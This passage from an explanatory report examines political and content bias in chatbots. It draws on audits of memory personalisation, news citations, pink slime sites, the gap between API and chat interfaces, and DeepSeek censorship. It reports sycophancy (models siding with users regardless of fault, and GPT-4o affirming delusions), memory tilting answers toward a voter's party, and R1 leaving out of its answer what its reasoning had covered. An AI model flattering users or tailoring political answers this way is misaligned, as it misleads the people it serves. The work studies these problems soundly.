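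The lean also appears when models write texts instead of answering a questionnaire. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that the Chalmers team later adapted. The researchers gave eight models from 2024 a thousand writing tasks on each of 212 issues, with five texts per prompt. Each model was consistent on at least 70% of the issues, meaning that at least half of its texts on an issue took the same stance, which could be neutral. All the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20 issues for which the researchers had data on American voters.

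*IssueBench* helps explain the gap between the two 2026 audits. It found a left-wing lean in the United States with long texts and ordinary writing tasks, so the Post's 30-word limit isn't necessary for such a result. Other possible explanations include newer models and the change of country, since an American Democrat's position may be close to the centre in Sweden. But 20 issues are a small sample of American politics, and Röttger and colleagues note that their results can't identify the cause of the lean. A model might support same-sex marriage because its developers trained it to be fair and kind, without training it to favour a party.

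Human readers have reported a similar lean. In a Stanford and Dartmouth study, more than 10,000 Americans compared answers from 24 models to 30 political questions without knowing which model had written them. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the questions. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed on the direction, and rated OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's the most neutral.

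A year later, the Post tested newer models with a different scoring method and put the same two companies at the extremes, which is hard to explain as an accident of wording. But both studies were American, and *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, the researchers' own paper, acknowledges that people can perceive accurate information as partisan. The dashboard study also found that a simple instruction to be neutral clearly reduced the perceived slant, so two auditors with different system prompts could get different results from the same model.

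Many models favour the progressive position on particular issues in American politics, even when the questions are reworded. A single left-right score for a model is much less reliable, because it depends on which issues the test includes and whether the model has to choose an answer, write text or give advice.

### What systematic variation can settle

A design that varies the wording on purpose can measure how much of a result comes from the test. Debevc and colleagues split the variation in a model's score C into two parts, where s is one set-up, meaning a particular combination of wording, language, answer format and so on:

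Var(C) = E_s[Var(C | s)] + Var_s(E[C | s])

The total variance in a model's scores has two parts. The first is the average variance within a set-up, which comes from the model's uncertainty about its answers. The second is the variance between the average scores of different set-ups. Suppose a model has an average economic score of −4 with one wording and −2 with another, and the scores within each wording have a variance of 3. The variance between the two averages is 1, so the total is 4, and a quarter of it comes from wording. Both averages are negative, so the model leans left with either wording. If the averages were −1 and +1, the direction of the lean would depend on the wording.

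Because Debevc and colleagues vary several features at once, they can estimate the share of the variation each one causes. They also rotate the order and labels of the options, so a model that always picks the first option averages out at the centre of the map instead of appearing to hold a view. However, a model that always picks "agree" can still land near an edge.

Such a design also needs identical repeats for comparison. *BiAxisBias* (2026) had eight models judge 40 statements. When the same question was asked three times, 6.25% of the answers changed at least once. With three equivalent wordings, an average of 10.5% did. More than half of the apparent effect of wording would therefore have appeared without any rewording. The difference between the two rates is about 4 points, but with only eight models, its margin of error runs from about −0.5 to 9, so rewording may have no extra effect.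 The wordings in this test were very similar, so the result doesn't apply to larger changes such as calling a policy new.

The same approach could resolve the disagreement about GPT. An auditor would test one fixed version on the same issues, using all eight combinations of three choices: a 30-word limit or full length, a question or a writing task, and a policy described as new or existing. The auditor would score each text both as left or right and as for or against, which requires no extra prompts. If GPT's answers were one-sided only under the word limit, the limit would explain the Post's result. If they were one-sided in all eight combinations, the model's version or the choice of issues would be a better explanation.

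No experiment of this kind can show which wording is correct. An average over many prompts still depends on the mix of tasks, and a mix with more persuasive speeches will give different results from one with more summaries. Bruinsma and colleagues chose their 77 tasks by judgement and say the set doesn't represent how often Swedish voters make each request. Estimating the bias voters encounter would require data on what they ask.

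## How memory, web search and filters change a chatbot's answers

The Washington Post and Chalmers audits sent their prompts through APIs with no chat history, so nothing from a user's earlier conversations could affect the answers. On ChatGPT's website or in its app, memory, web search and filters can change the answer, and whoever publishes it may have picked it from several drafts.

### What ChatGPT remembers about a voter

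The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit that a Princeton University team ran inside people's own ChatGPT accounts from 31 October to 3 November 2026, just before the American midterm elections. The 160 participants lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. They installed a browser extension that sent political questions to ChatGPT and recorded the replies. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice, such as whom a Texas voter should choose if the cost of living matters most to them.

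The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. ChatGPT's memory can include details the user never asked it to keep. The participants told the researchers which party they supported and how they planned to vote, but the researchers never passed this on to ChatGPT, so it could only infer a user's politics from what the account already contained.

Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, scored the slant of every answer on a seven-point scale from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). They compared the four answers to each question side by side, in shuffled order, and were not told which had used memory.

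The audit needed more than one answer per setting to separate the effect of memory from chance, because ChatGPT rarely writes the same text twice. Suppose memory makes no difference and each answer is equally likely to be rated 0 or +1. An answer with memory and one without will still differ by a point half the time, so the average gap between the settings is 0.5. Two answers from the same setting also differ by 0.5 on average, so subtracting this ordinary variation from the gap between the settings correctly gives zero.

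The Princeton team made the same subtraction and found a remaining gap of 0.12 standard deviations (p < 0.001), or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread. This gap counts movement in either direction. Taking direction into account, the team found that memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party (p < 0.05).

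Nobody would notice a shift this small by reading a few answers. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen answer to a Democratic user with memory will be more Democratic than one without memory about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if memory had no effect. The average shift towards the user's party is about 0.08 points. Memory could be moving one answer in twelve by a whole point and leaving the rest alone, or it could be moving nearly every answer very slightly. A voter who gets a strongly altered answer might be affected more than one who gets a slightly altered answer.

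The two examples in the post show shifts much larger than the average. A Republican who cared most about prescription drug costs asked whom to vote for in Ohio, and the answer scored −1.5 with memory off and 0 with it on. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer that scored 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and scored −3. That 3-point change is more than thirty times the average shift, though some of it may be ordinary variation between answers.

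The judges found that ChatGPT told people outright how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to the voting questions. Memory was on for both, but this is weak evidence that memory makes recommendations more likely. About half of the 576 answers used memory, so both recommendations would fall in that half about one time in four even if memory had no effect.

The slant seems to come from what the answers emphasise, since the team found no substantial differences in tone or sources. Memory changed the slant most for questions about news. Tameez (2026) quotes two smaller differences in a Nieman Lab item with the same title. Answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

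Memory counts as a source of bias here because the researchers varied only that setting and the answers changed. But the setting turns everything ChatGPT remembers on or off at once, so the audit can't show whether a user's political remarks mattered more than, say, their job or home town. Even with memory off, the model often still has access to the user's full name, approximate location and some data about how they use the product, so those answers may already have been slightly personalized.

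These results are preliminary, and the team warns that the numbers may change as it refines its methods and data. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy republished the post on 18 November with the same figures and warning.

Some personalisation is useful. A farmer who asks about tariffs may well prefer an answer about crops. But whether personalisation counts as bias depends on the standard of comparison. If the standard is equal treatment, it is biased to give two neighbours who ask the same question different accounts of the same election, each tilted a little towards what the reader already believes. An audit that averaged over equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could miss this completely, because the two shifts would cancel out.

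### Which news outlets ChatGPT cites

Memory hardly changed the sources cited in the Princeton audit, but using the API instead of the chat interface can change them a great deal. When a chatbot searches the web, its software queries a search index and passes extracts from the results to the model, which links to some of those pages. An outlet may be missing because it blocks the AI company's access, because the index ranks it low, or because the model received the page but didn't cite it.

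Researchers at the University of Hamburg and the Leibniz Institute for Media Research collected more than 24,000 ChatGPT answers to questions about news in German-speaking countries over five weeks. According to The Decoder, outlets owned by the publisher Axel Springer, mainly welt.de and bild.de, made up about 13% of the references in the web interface but only 2% through the API. Welt.de was the most cited source in the web interface and bild.de the fifth, but they ranked 61st and 158th through the API.

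Axel Springer has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, so an obvious suspicion is that such deals influence which sources ChatGPT shows. In *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT favours publishers with these agreements. They found more of these publishers on the web interface than through the API, but the web interface's sources also matched general measures of popularity more closely. The API returned more encyclopedias and lesser-known sites.

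Popularity could explain part of the Axel Springer result. Germany's public broadcasters, which are not part of the Axel Springer deal, supplied 12.2% of sources through the API and 34.6% through the web interface, 2.8 times as much. If Axel Springer's share had grown by the same factor, it would have risen from 2% to about 6%, not 13%. This comparison is rough, because the web interface may favour some popular outlets more than others, but a general preference for well-known media doesn't seem to account for the whole difference.

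A licence can also increase citations of a partner even if nobody at OpenAI decides to promote it or instructs the model or the search software to favour it. When OpenAI (2025) announced its agreement with the Guardian's publisher, it said ChatGPT's users would get direct access to the paper's reporting and extended summaries of it, with attribution and links. ChatGPT may cite an outlet more often when it can use more of the outlet's text.

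Publishers' own decisions also affect which news sources a chatbot uses. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), an analysis by a British think tank, found that the Guardian, Reuters and the Independent were ChatGPT's top three news sources, while the BBC ranked below GB News, Al Jazeera and Marie Claire. IPPR notes that AI companies pay for some outlets' work, while their tools leave out others that block access. The BBC's low ranking therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI prefers its partners.

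Abu-Fadel (August 2026), in *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds*, reports that news pages from OpenAI's partners received an average of 10.2 citations each on ChatGPT, compared with 6.9 for pages from other publishers. The figures come from two vendors, Press Ranger and OtterlyAI, which matched 129.3 million citations across seven AI platforms. OpenAI may have signed deals with publishers that ChatGPT would have cited often anyway. But publishers that had deals with Google or Perplexity had no comparable advantage on those companies' platforms, which makes that explanation less convincing.

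By contrast, Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT's Search Index Serves Small Sites Too, Data Shows*, reports no difference in how OpenAI's search index served licensed and unlicensed sites. This counts against the simplest commercial explanation, that the index ranks licensed sites higher. Both findings could be right if the advantage arises later, when the software prepares the extracts or the model chooses its links.

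The two channels also differ outside the news. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) compared product recommendations from chat interfaces and APIs. The two answers had no website in common in 60.9% of pairs for ChatGPT and 43.4% for Gemini. ChatGPT's chat interface relied mostly on editorial and review sites, while its API cited more manufacturers and brands. Licensed publishers may also review products, so this doesn't rule out a commercial influence on ChatGPT. But the gap for Gemini suggests that chat products and APIs often search differently for reasons unrelated to OpenAI's contracts.

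OpenAI hasn't explained the difference that the German researchers found, but a new licence offers a way to test the commercial explanation. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI announced a deal to include summaries and excerpts of articles from the French newspaper Le Figaro in ChatGPT, with links. Someone who had counted Le Figaro's citations before the deal could count them again afterwards, in both the chat interface and the API, and do the same for French papers whose arrangements hadn't changed. If only Le Figaro's share rose, and only in the chat interface, that would be much stronger evidence for the licence's effect than the Axel Springer comparison, which covers a single five-week period.

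Two conservative outlets made up a large share of ChatGPT's German sources, but the sources were not conservative overall. Most of their average scores on a seven-point scale of political leaning lay between 3.89 and 3.98, with no meaningful difference from the German population. When asked for a broader range of sources, ChatGPT listed 1.9 times as many sites in its web interface and 1.4 times as many through the API, but these included more partisan and propaganda outlets and sometimes web addresses that didn't exist.

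### Partisan sites that look like local newspapers

People outside an AI company can influence its chatbot's answers by publishing pages for the chatbot to find. In September 2026, Politico Magazine published an audit by analysts at NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. They studied "pink slime" sites, which look like independent local newspapers but belong to political networks. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the main results.

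The analysts asked seven chatbots about topics from six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of the sites, and only one answer mentioned that such a source was partisan. In 7.7% of answers, the text cited only pink slime sites, although the list at the end included other sources.

| Chatbot | Answers citing a pink slime site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
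| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

Each of the seven chatbots gave only 24 of the 168 answers, so small differences in the ranking mean little. Claude's 50% and Copilot's 54.2%, for example, differ by one answer. The overall rate isn't an estimate for ordinary election questions, because the analysts deliberately asked about subjects that these sites had covered.

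The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts suggest that the gap arises because the progressive sites post far more often. A search system with no political preference would find more left-wing pages if more existed. Political bias in the models could also produce the gap. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could give a model equal numbers of pages from both sides and count how many it cites from each.

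Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) notes that NewsGuard has an interest in the result, because it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. But other reporting supports the basic finding. Werdmuller's *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (2026) quotes Washington Post tests in which ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief, a little-known site, in 22% of its election answers and Copilot cited it in 75%. One man runs the site and built it with AI. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofits, but in the second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief too.

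The company that runs the search can limit this influence. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, describes sites of unknown origin that targeted important races for the House of Representatives. ChatGPT used them in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

These counts don't measure the slant of the answers. A chatbot can take a polling date from a partisan site without repeating its politics, or cite a respectable newspaper and still write a one-sided summary. The Princeton audit found that slant changed while the sources hardly did, so researchers need to measure both. They could test the search layer better by asking the same questions with and without the pink slime pages in the model's input, then rating both sets of answers for slant.

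### Stricter answers in the chat interface

A company may also treat a request more cautiously in its public chatbot than in its API. For *Dual Standards* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent 100 sensitive prompts to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash through both in October 2025. The prompts covered subjects such as religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality, gender, violence and drugs, and ranged from "What happened in Tiananmen Square?" to a request for help with killing a country's leader.

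Each statement produced one answer from the API and one from the chat interface. Two researchers together decided which answer in each pair was more moderated, meaning that the model held back more or added more warnings. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the same pairs separately. The table counts the pairs in which the judge saw a difference, out of 100 for each model.

| Judge | Gemini: chat stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: chat stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
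|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

All three judges found the chat interface stricter more often than they found the API stricter, which Lipphardt and colleagues take as strong support for their conclusion. But the size of the difference depends almost entirely on the judge. When comparing ChatGPT's answers, Claude Haiku found the chat answer stricter in 78 pairs, while the human judges found it stricter in 3.

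Only Claude's counts are clearly too uneven to be due to chance. If the two channels were equally strict and each difference fell to one side at random, a split at least as uneven as GPT-4o's 18 to 9 would occur about 12% of the time. One at least as uneven as GPT-4o's 18 to 13 for ChatGPT would occur nearly half the time. The researchers' own splits, 6 to 4 and 3 to 1, would be even more likely. A reader who trusts the human judges most would conclude that the two channels were about equally strict in this sample.

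Lipphardt and colleagues also used a small classifier that labelled each answer without seeing the other half of the pair. Overall, it marked 82% of chat answers and 58% of API answers as moderated, which seems to confirm their result, but the chat interface had the higher rate only for ChatGPT. The classifier marked 86% of ChatGPT's chat answers and 26% of its API answers, compared with 78% and 89% for Gemini.

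The judges apparently disagreed about what moderation is. Over half of the sharpest disagreements concerned answers that gave the information but added cautions, which some judges counted as moderation and others saw as useful context. Claude and the human judges gave the same verdict on only 14% of the ChatGPT pairs. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.04, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers had also wanted to use Gemini as a judge, but it blocked every attempt for safety reasons.

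Length may also have affected the verdicts. ChatGPT's chat answers averaged 2,752 characters, about twice as long as its API answers, so they had more room for warnings. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini's chat answers were shorter than its API answers and Claude still judged the chat answers stricter far more often.

A repeat of the experiment could fill two gaps. The original collected only one answer per statement and channel, so it did not measure how much answers from the same channel differ, a comparison the Princeton audit depends on. It also included no harmless statements, so a chat product that adds more advice to every answer, including answers about harmless subjects such as baking bread, would look stricter on sensitive subjects without having any special rule for them.

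Even if the difference were confirmed, something other than a filter could have caused it. Lipphardt and colleagues put the sentence "You are an expert at responding to statements" in the system prompt when they used the API, but had to put it in the user's message in the chat interface. The experiment with socialists and centrists suggests that moving text between those positions may change an answer by itself. The chat products may also have used hidden instructions or different settings. Lipphardt and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see these mechanisms from outside, but they think the large differences in answer length point to different generation settings rather than a filter that cuts answers afterwards.

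### Choosing one draft out of five

A filter can bias a collection of texts without editing any of them if it removes one kind more often than another. Suppose a news site uses a model to write articles about a planned ring road, and 20 of every 100 drafts favour the road. If a filter blocks half of the other 80 and none of the favourable ones, 60 drafts remain, and a third of them favour the road.

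An editor can have a much stronger effect by choosing among drafts. Suppose the site's editor wants the road built and asks the model for five drafts of every article. Whenever at least one draft is favourable, the editor publishes a favourable one. The probability that a single draft is not favourable is 0.8, so the probability that none of the five is favourable is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.33. The other 67% of the time, the editor has a favourable draft to publish. In general, if a share p of drafts is favourable and the editor sees n drafts, the published share is

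1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Drafts per article | Published articles in favour, if 20% of drafts are | Published articles in favour, if 5% of drafts are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 36% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 23% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% |
| 20 | 99% | 64% |

Even if the prompt is neutral and the model writes every published word, the editor adds 47 percentage points to the favourable share by discarding the other drafts. A weaker preference still has a large effect. If the editor looks for a favourable draft only half the time and otherwise picks one at random, 44% of the published articles favour the road.

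The formula assumes that the five drafts are independent. If the model writes nearly the same article every time, the editor has little to choose from. In the extreme case, where all the drafts always agree with each other, the published share stays at 20% however many the editor requests. The variety that makes a model's output more balanced therefore also gives an editor more power over what readers see.

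Choosing among drafts can introduce bias even if no biased person makes the choice. Software could pick the draft predicted to get the most clicks, and if readers prefer good news about the road, the articles will lean that way too. A user who regenerates an answer until the chatbot agrees, then posts that answer online, is also selecting what gets published, as an editor would.

Readers can't tell from the published articles how biased the model is. If 67% of the articles favour the road, it could be that 67% of the model's drafts do and the editor publishes everything. It could also be that 43% of drafts favour the road and the editor chooses from two per article, or that 20% do and the editor chooses from five. The site could settle the question by keeping its rejected drafts, because a random draft from each set of five would show what readers would have seen without the editor's choice.

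## Why outsiders cannot trace a bias to one layer

Auditors of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini usually see only the finished answers, not any rejected drafts, but they can send the same question through both the API and the chat interface. If the answers differ systematically, the auditors can try changing the API's settings one at a time until its answers resemble those from the chat interface.

In a study at Stanford University, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found a clear gap between API and chatbot results, but none of the settings they could change fully explained it.

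### The same questions by two routes

The Stanford team tested seven systems: GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT, three Claude models, and Gemini 3 Flash in its fast and thinking modes. Between March and May 2026, the team sent each system 1,458 prompts, each five times per route, and collected about 102,000 answers.

Seven of the nine tests measure knowledge and reasoning, from school maths to expert-level facts. The other two, BBQ and AITA, are more closely related to bias. BBQ describes a short scene involving people from different social groups and asks a question about them, with "Not enough information" as one of three options. A model that relies on stereotypes will pick the wrong option. AITA uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each post is paired with a rewritten version in which the writer is at fault, and the model fails if it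 sides with the writer both times. On all nine tests, a higher score is better.

Wang and colleagues removed as many other differences between the routes as they could. They switched off memory, personalisation, web search and other tools. Gemini's search had no off switch, so they asked it in the prompt not to search. They used a fresh browser profile for each run and sent each question by both routes within seconds, so that an update was unlikely to fall between the two. Their software reduced every answer to plain text before scoring.

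On average, systems scored 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the chat interface, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 5.6. All seven scored higher through the API, by between 1.9 and 4.6 points. The difference was too large to put down to chance in 42 of the 63 combinations of system and test, and the API score was higher in 40 of those 42.

| System | Test | API | Chat interface |
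|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | AITA | 72.6% | 44.2% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | WinoGrande (which of two words fits a gap) | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | AITA | 85.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | BBQ | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | BBQ | 91.5% | 93.9% |

The first three rows show the largest gaps in the study. Claude Haiku sided with both versions of the writer in about 27% of pairs through the API and 56% in the chat. Someone who judged its sycophancy from the API would expect about half as much as chat users get.

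In the last two rows, GPT 5.4 Thinking did better than GPT 5.3 Instant on BBQ, the social-bias test, through the API but worse in the chat. Both differences are small. The test has 200 questions, so the 1.3-point lead through the API is less than three questions, and the 3.1-point gap in the chat is about six. In a separate check with GPT 5.3 Instant, one of three ChatGPT accounts scored about 3 points lower than the other two. That could be chance (p = 0.08), but it is about as large as GPT 5.3 Instant's lead in the chat. BBQ scores also count every kind of wrong answer, so they don't show which way a model is biased.

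According to the paper's main text, each BBQ question was asked in a new chat, but according to an appendix, all 200 were asked in one conversation. The choice probably made little difference, because when Wang and colleagues repeated the test with new chats on two systems, the scores were nearly the same.

Whether people use a model through the API or the chat can matter as much as which model they use. For GPT 5.4 Thinking, the average gap between the API and the chat was about 5 points. Through the API, GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 with reasoning turned off differed by an average of 4.5 points per test, in either direction.

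### Rebuilding the chat product from outside

The hidden system prompt is an obvious possible cause of any difference between a product's output and its API's, since a plain API request doesn't include it. Purported copies of these prompts circulate online, but they may be incomplete or out of date. Wang and colleagues had copies for five of the seven systems and added them to their API requests.

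With the circulated prompts, the API became about as inconsistent as the chat. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 97.2% of the time in the plain API, 95.4% with the prompts and 94.8% in the chat. Chance could explain the difference between the last two figures.

The prompts did not close the gap in accuracy. Wang and colleagues report that the average gap went from 6.5 points to 6.4, but the individual results they list give averages of about 3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 with them. Equal consistency is also weak evidence that two systems match, since they can change their answers equally often but on different questions.

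The AITA scores show how badly an average can mislead here.

| System | Plain API | API with circulated prompt | Chat interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 67.6% | 56.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |
| Average of the five | 78.9% | 69.9% | 69.5% |

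The prompts roughly reproduce the chat product's score only for GPT 5.4 Thinking. Gemini's prompt lowered its score far below the chat product's, and the prompt for Claude Opus made it less sycophantic even though the chat product was more sycophantic. These errors happen to cancel in the bottom row, so the prompts appear to match the chat products almost perfectly there.

The prompts worked better on BBQ, where they moved four of the five systems closer to their chat scores, and the average size of the gap fell from about 2.5 points to 1.4. With 200 questions, one point is only two answers, so this is only weak evidence that hidden instructions affect the social-bias score.

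The sampler explained even less. Wang and colleagues ran four models on BBQ and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a scene, at three temperatures and two top-p settings. For each model on each test, accuracy varied by at most 1.6 points, and none of the eight comparisons showed a statistically significant effect. Changing how much the models reasoned before answering had a significant effect in one of eight comparisons, GPT 5.4 on HellaSwag, where scores varied by 2.2 points.

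In these experiments, the researchers did not vary the sampler or the amount of reasoning on AITA or WinoGrande, the tests with the largest gaps. A lower reasoning setting in the chat could therefore still partly explain why GPT 5.4 Thinking lost 19 points on WinoGrande. The researchers also changed only one setting at a time, but a temperature that makes no difference to a plain request might matter when the product's real system prompt is present.

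### One name, possibly two sets of weights

The main limit of the Stanford audit is that a chat product and the API model it was compared with may not use the same weights. Wang and colleagues matched each chat product to the API model with the closest name, using the companies' documentation and release notes. Companies generally don't reveal which exact version produced a given answer in the chat. If the chat runs a smaller or newer version, part of the gap comes from using two different models, and no prompt or sampler setting would reproduce that part.

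Even the API models that OpenAI offers specifically for evaluating ChatGPT's behaviour may not reproduce it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the API and chat versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns, with another model playing a suggestible user. Human graders scored each reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. GPT-4o averaged 12.7 through the API and 7.4 in the chat. GPT-5 averaged 1.95 and 2.26, a difference too small to be conclusive with 14 conversations per route. GPT-5's average was about 85% lower than GPT-4o's through the API, but about 70% lower in the chat.

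Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5's API with an August test that used the same opening prompts. In August, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help, by about ten to one. By October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour, although the API model's name had not changed. An auditor who tests the chat interface in one month and the API in another could easily mistake a model update for an effect of the interface.

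### When one and one make six

Even if outsiders knew exactly how a chatbot behaved before and after an update, they could not divide a bias between two layers that changed together. Suppose a company updates its chatbot's weights and system prompt on the same night. Women make up 50% of the good managers the chatbot describes before the update and 56% afterwards. Engineers inside the company can also run the old weights with the new prompt and the new weights with the old prompt, two combinations that users never saw.

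| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 50% | 51% |
| New weights | 51% | 56% |

The new weights alone add 1 point, and so does the new prompt alone, but together they add 6. This could happen if the new prompt contains the line about a head nurse and the new weights are better at following instructions. The line would then have little effect on the old model's portrait, but the new model would base its whole portrait on it.

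The number of the 6 points attributed to the weights depends on whether the engineers change the weights or the prompt first. If they change the weights first, the share of women goes from 50% to 51%, so the weights account for 1 point and the prompt for the other 5. If they change the prompt first, the weights take the share from 51% to 56% and account for 5 points. Nothing in the table makes either order more correct.

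One option is to average over both orders, which assigns 3 points to the weights and 3 to the prompt. Game theorists call this the Shapley value, and its shares add up to the total. Adding the effects of making each change alone would leave 4 of the 6 points unexplained, and adding the effects of undoing each change alone would give 10 points. But the average is a convention. No experiment in the table produces a change of 3 points, and another reasonable convention would assign 1 point to the weights, 1 to the prompt and 4 to the combination.

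The answers of 1 and 5 are useful for different decisions. A company considering new weights with its old prompt should expect a change of 1 point. If it already uses both the new weights and the new prompt, it can remove 5 points by restoring either the old weights or the old prompt.

Public explanations are hard to judge when a bias depends on both the prompt and the weights. After a scandal, the company could remove the new prompt, see most of the bias disappear and truthfully say the prompt was responsible, while a rival team could restore the old weights, get the same result and blame the model. xAI ran this type of experiment when it tested the old instructions behind Grok's antisemitic posts, so even a complete record of the test might not have ruled out a large contribution from the weights.

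Outsiders see only the 50% and the 56%. These figures fit the table above, but they would also fit if the weights added all 6 points, or if the weights added 10 and the prompt removed 4. The problem grows quickly with more layers. Wang and colleagues divide the path from request to answer into nine layers, and if each had only two settings, there would be 512 combinations.

### What DeepSeek's open weights make possible

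The Chinese company DeepSeek runs a chat service and also releases the weights of its models, so researchers can run a model on their own computers and test it without the service's filters. This is one of the conditions missing from tests of the service alone. Several groups have used either the chat service or the released weights to study answers on subjects that are politically sensitive in China.

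In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 on questions about sensitive subjects. To exclude ordinary safety refusals, they removed any question that at least one of three American models treated as harmful. They kept about 10,030 English prompts to which R1 gave a refusal or a stock statement without reasoning first. In 97.3% of these cases, R1 gave a stock statement, such as a paragraph declaring that Taiwan has always been part of China.

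Naseh and colleagues report that the behaviour persists when R1 runs privately, without DeepSeek's online filters, so the source must be in the weights. The researchers kept only prompts that triggered the behaviour, so their set of 10,030 doesn't show how common it is. It also affects more than DeepSeek's own users, since other companies can build products on the same weights.

The hosted service adds another layer. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) put 80 questions to five Chinese chatbots in March 2025. They asked each question five times each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. DeepSeek's site, running the model V3, blocked 88 of the 240 versions of the questions at least once. The researchers used status messages from the server to distinguish blocks by a filter from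 refusals written by the model.

DeepSeek's filters acted on the question, after a web search, and on the answer. About 62% of the blocks came at the last point, after the model had begun to write. The question filter gave the same result in all five runs. The answer filter was much less predictable because it depended on what the model wrote each time. It usually blocked replies to "Who is the leader of China?", a harmless question whose answer names Xi Jinping.

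The arithmetic of the two updates applies here to a real product. A filter that reacts to a name acts only if the model writes that name, and the model's answer would have stayed on the screen without the filter. Ablove and colleagues can show where the block happened, but a percentage split between the filter and the model would again be a convention.

Their web search results are similarly hard to interpret. DeepSeek gave an unblocked answer in 22% of cases when it completed a search and in 88% when it skipped the search. The retrieved pages may have contained material that triggered the filter. But the service controlled when searches ran, and it may have searched more often for the most sensitive questions. Separating these two explanations would require asking the same questions with search forced on and forced off.

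The source of bias is less clear in DeepSeek's API. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used this API to ask R1 to comment on 646 topics from articles censored in China. The server rejected four of the prompts with an error message and returned nothing for eight. For another 72 topics, about 11%, the reasoning mentioned the topic's key words but the final answer contained none of them. None of this happened with 20 comparison topics, such as the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics.

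The four errors clearly come from the server. The 72 evasive answers are harder to trace to one layer. R1 may have learned to leave out what it had just reasoned about, but Qiu and colleagues point out that DeepSeek doesn't document whether any filter or other step comes between the reasoning and the answer. The measure is also crude, since an answer can discuss a topic in different words. Running the same 646 prompts on the released weights would show whether the omissions remain without DeepSeek's server.

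It is also unclear how closely DeepSeek's API matches its chat. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) uses the API in place of the chatbot because informal trials suggested that users would get the same experience. The API rejected fewer than 1% of the prompts in one study, while the chat blocked about 19% of attempts in the other. This seems to contradict the trials, but the two studies used different questions and models, so their rates cannot be compared directly.

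Government tests also suggest that the weights are a source of bias. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese state narratives as American models did. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the rate for DeepSeek's V3.1 was 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. TechRepublic attributes the pattern to the model because the weights ran locally. NIST is hardly neutral, since its announcement quotes the US commerce secretary on American dominance in AI, but others can download the same weights and repeat the test.

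The language of the question matters too. In a later test, NIST found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the Chinese state's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. The size of a bias in the weights therefore depends on the prompt.

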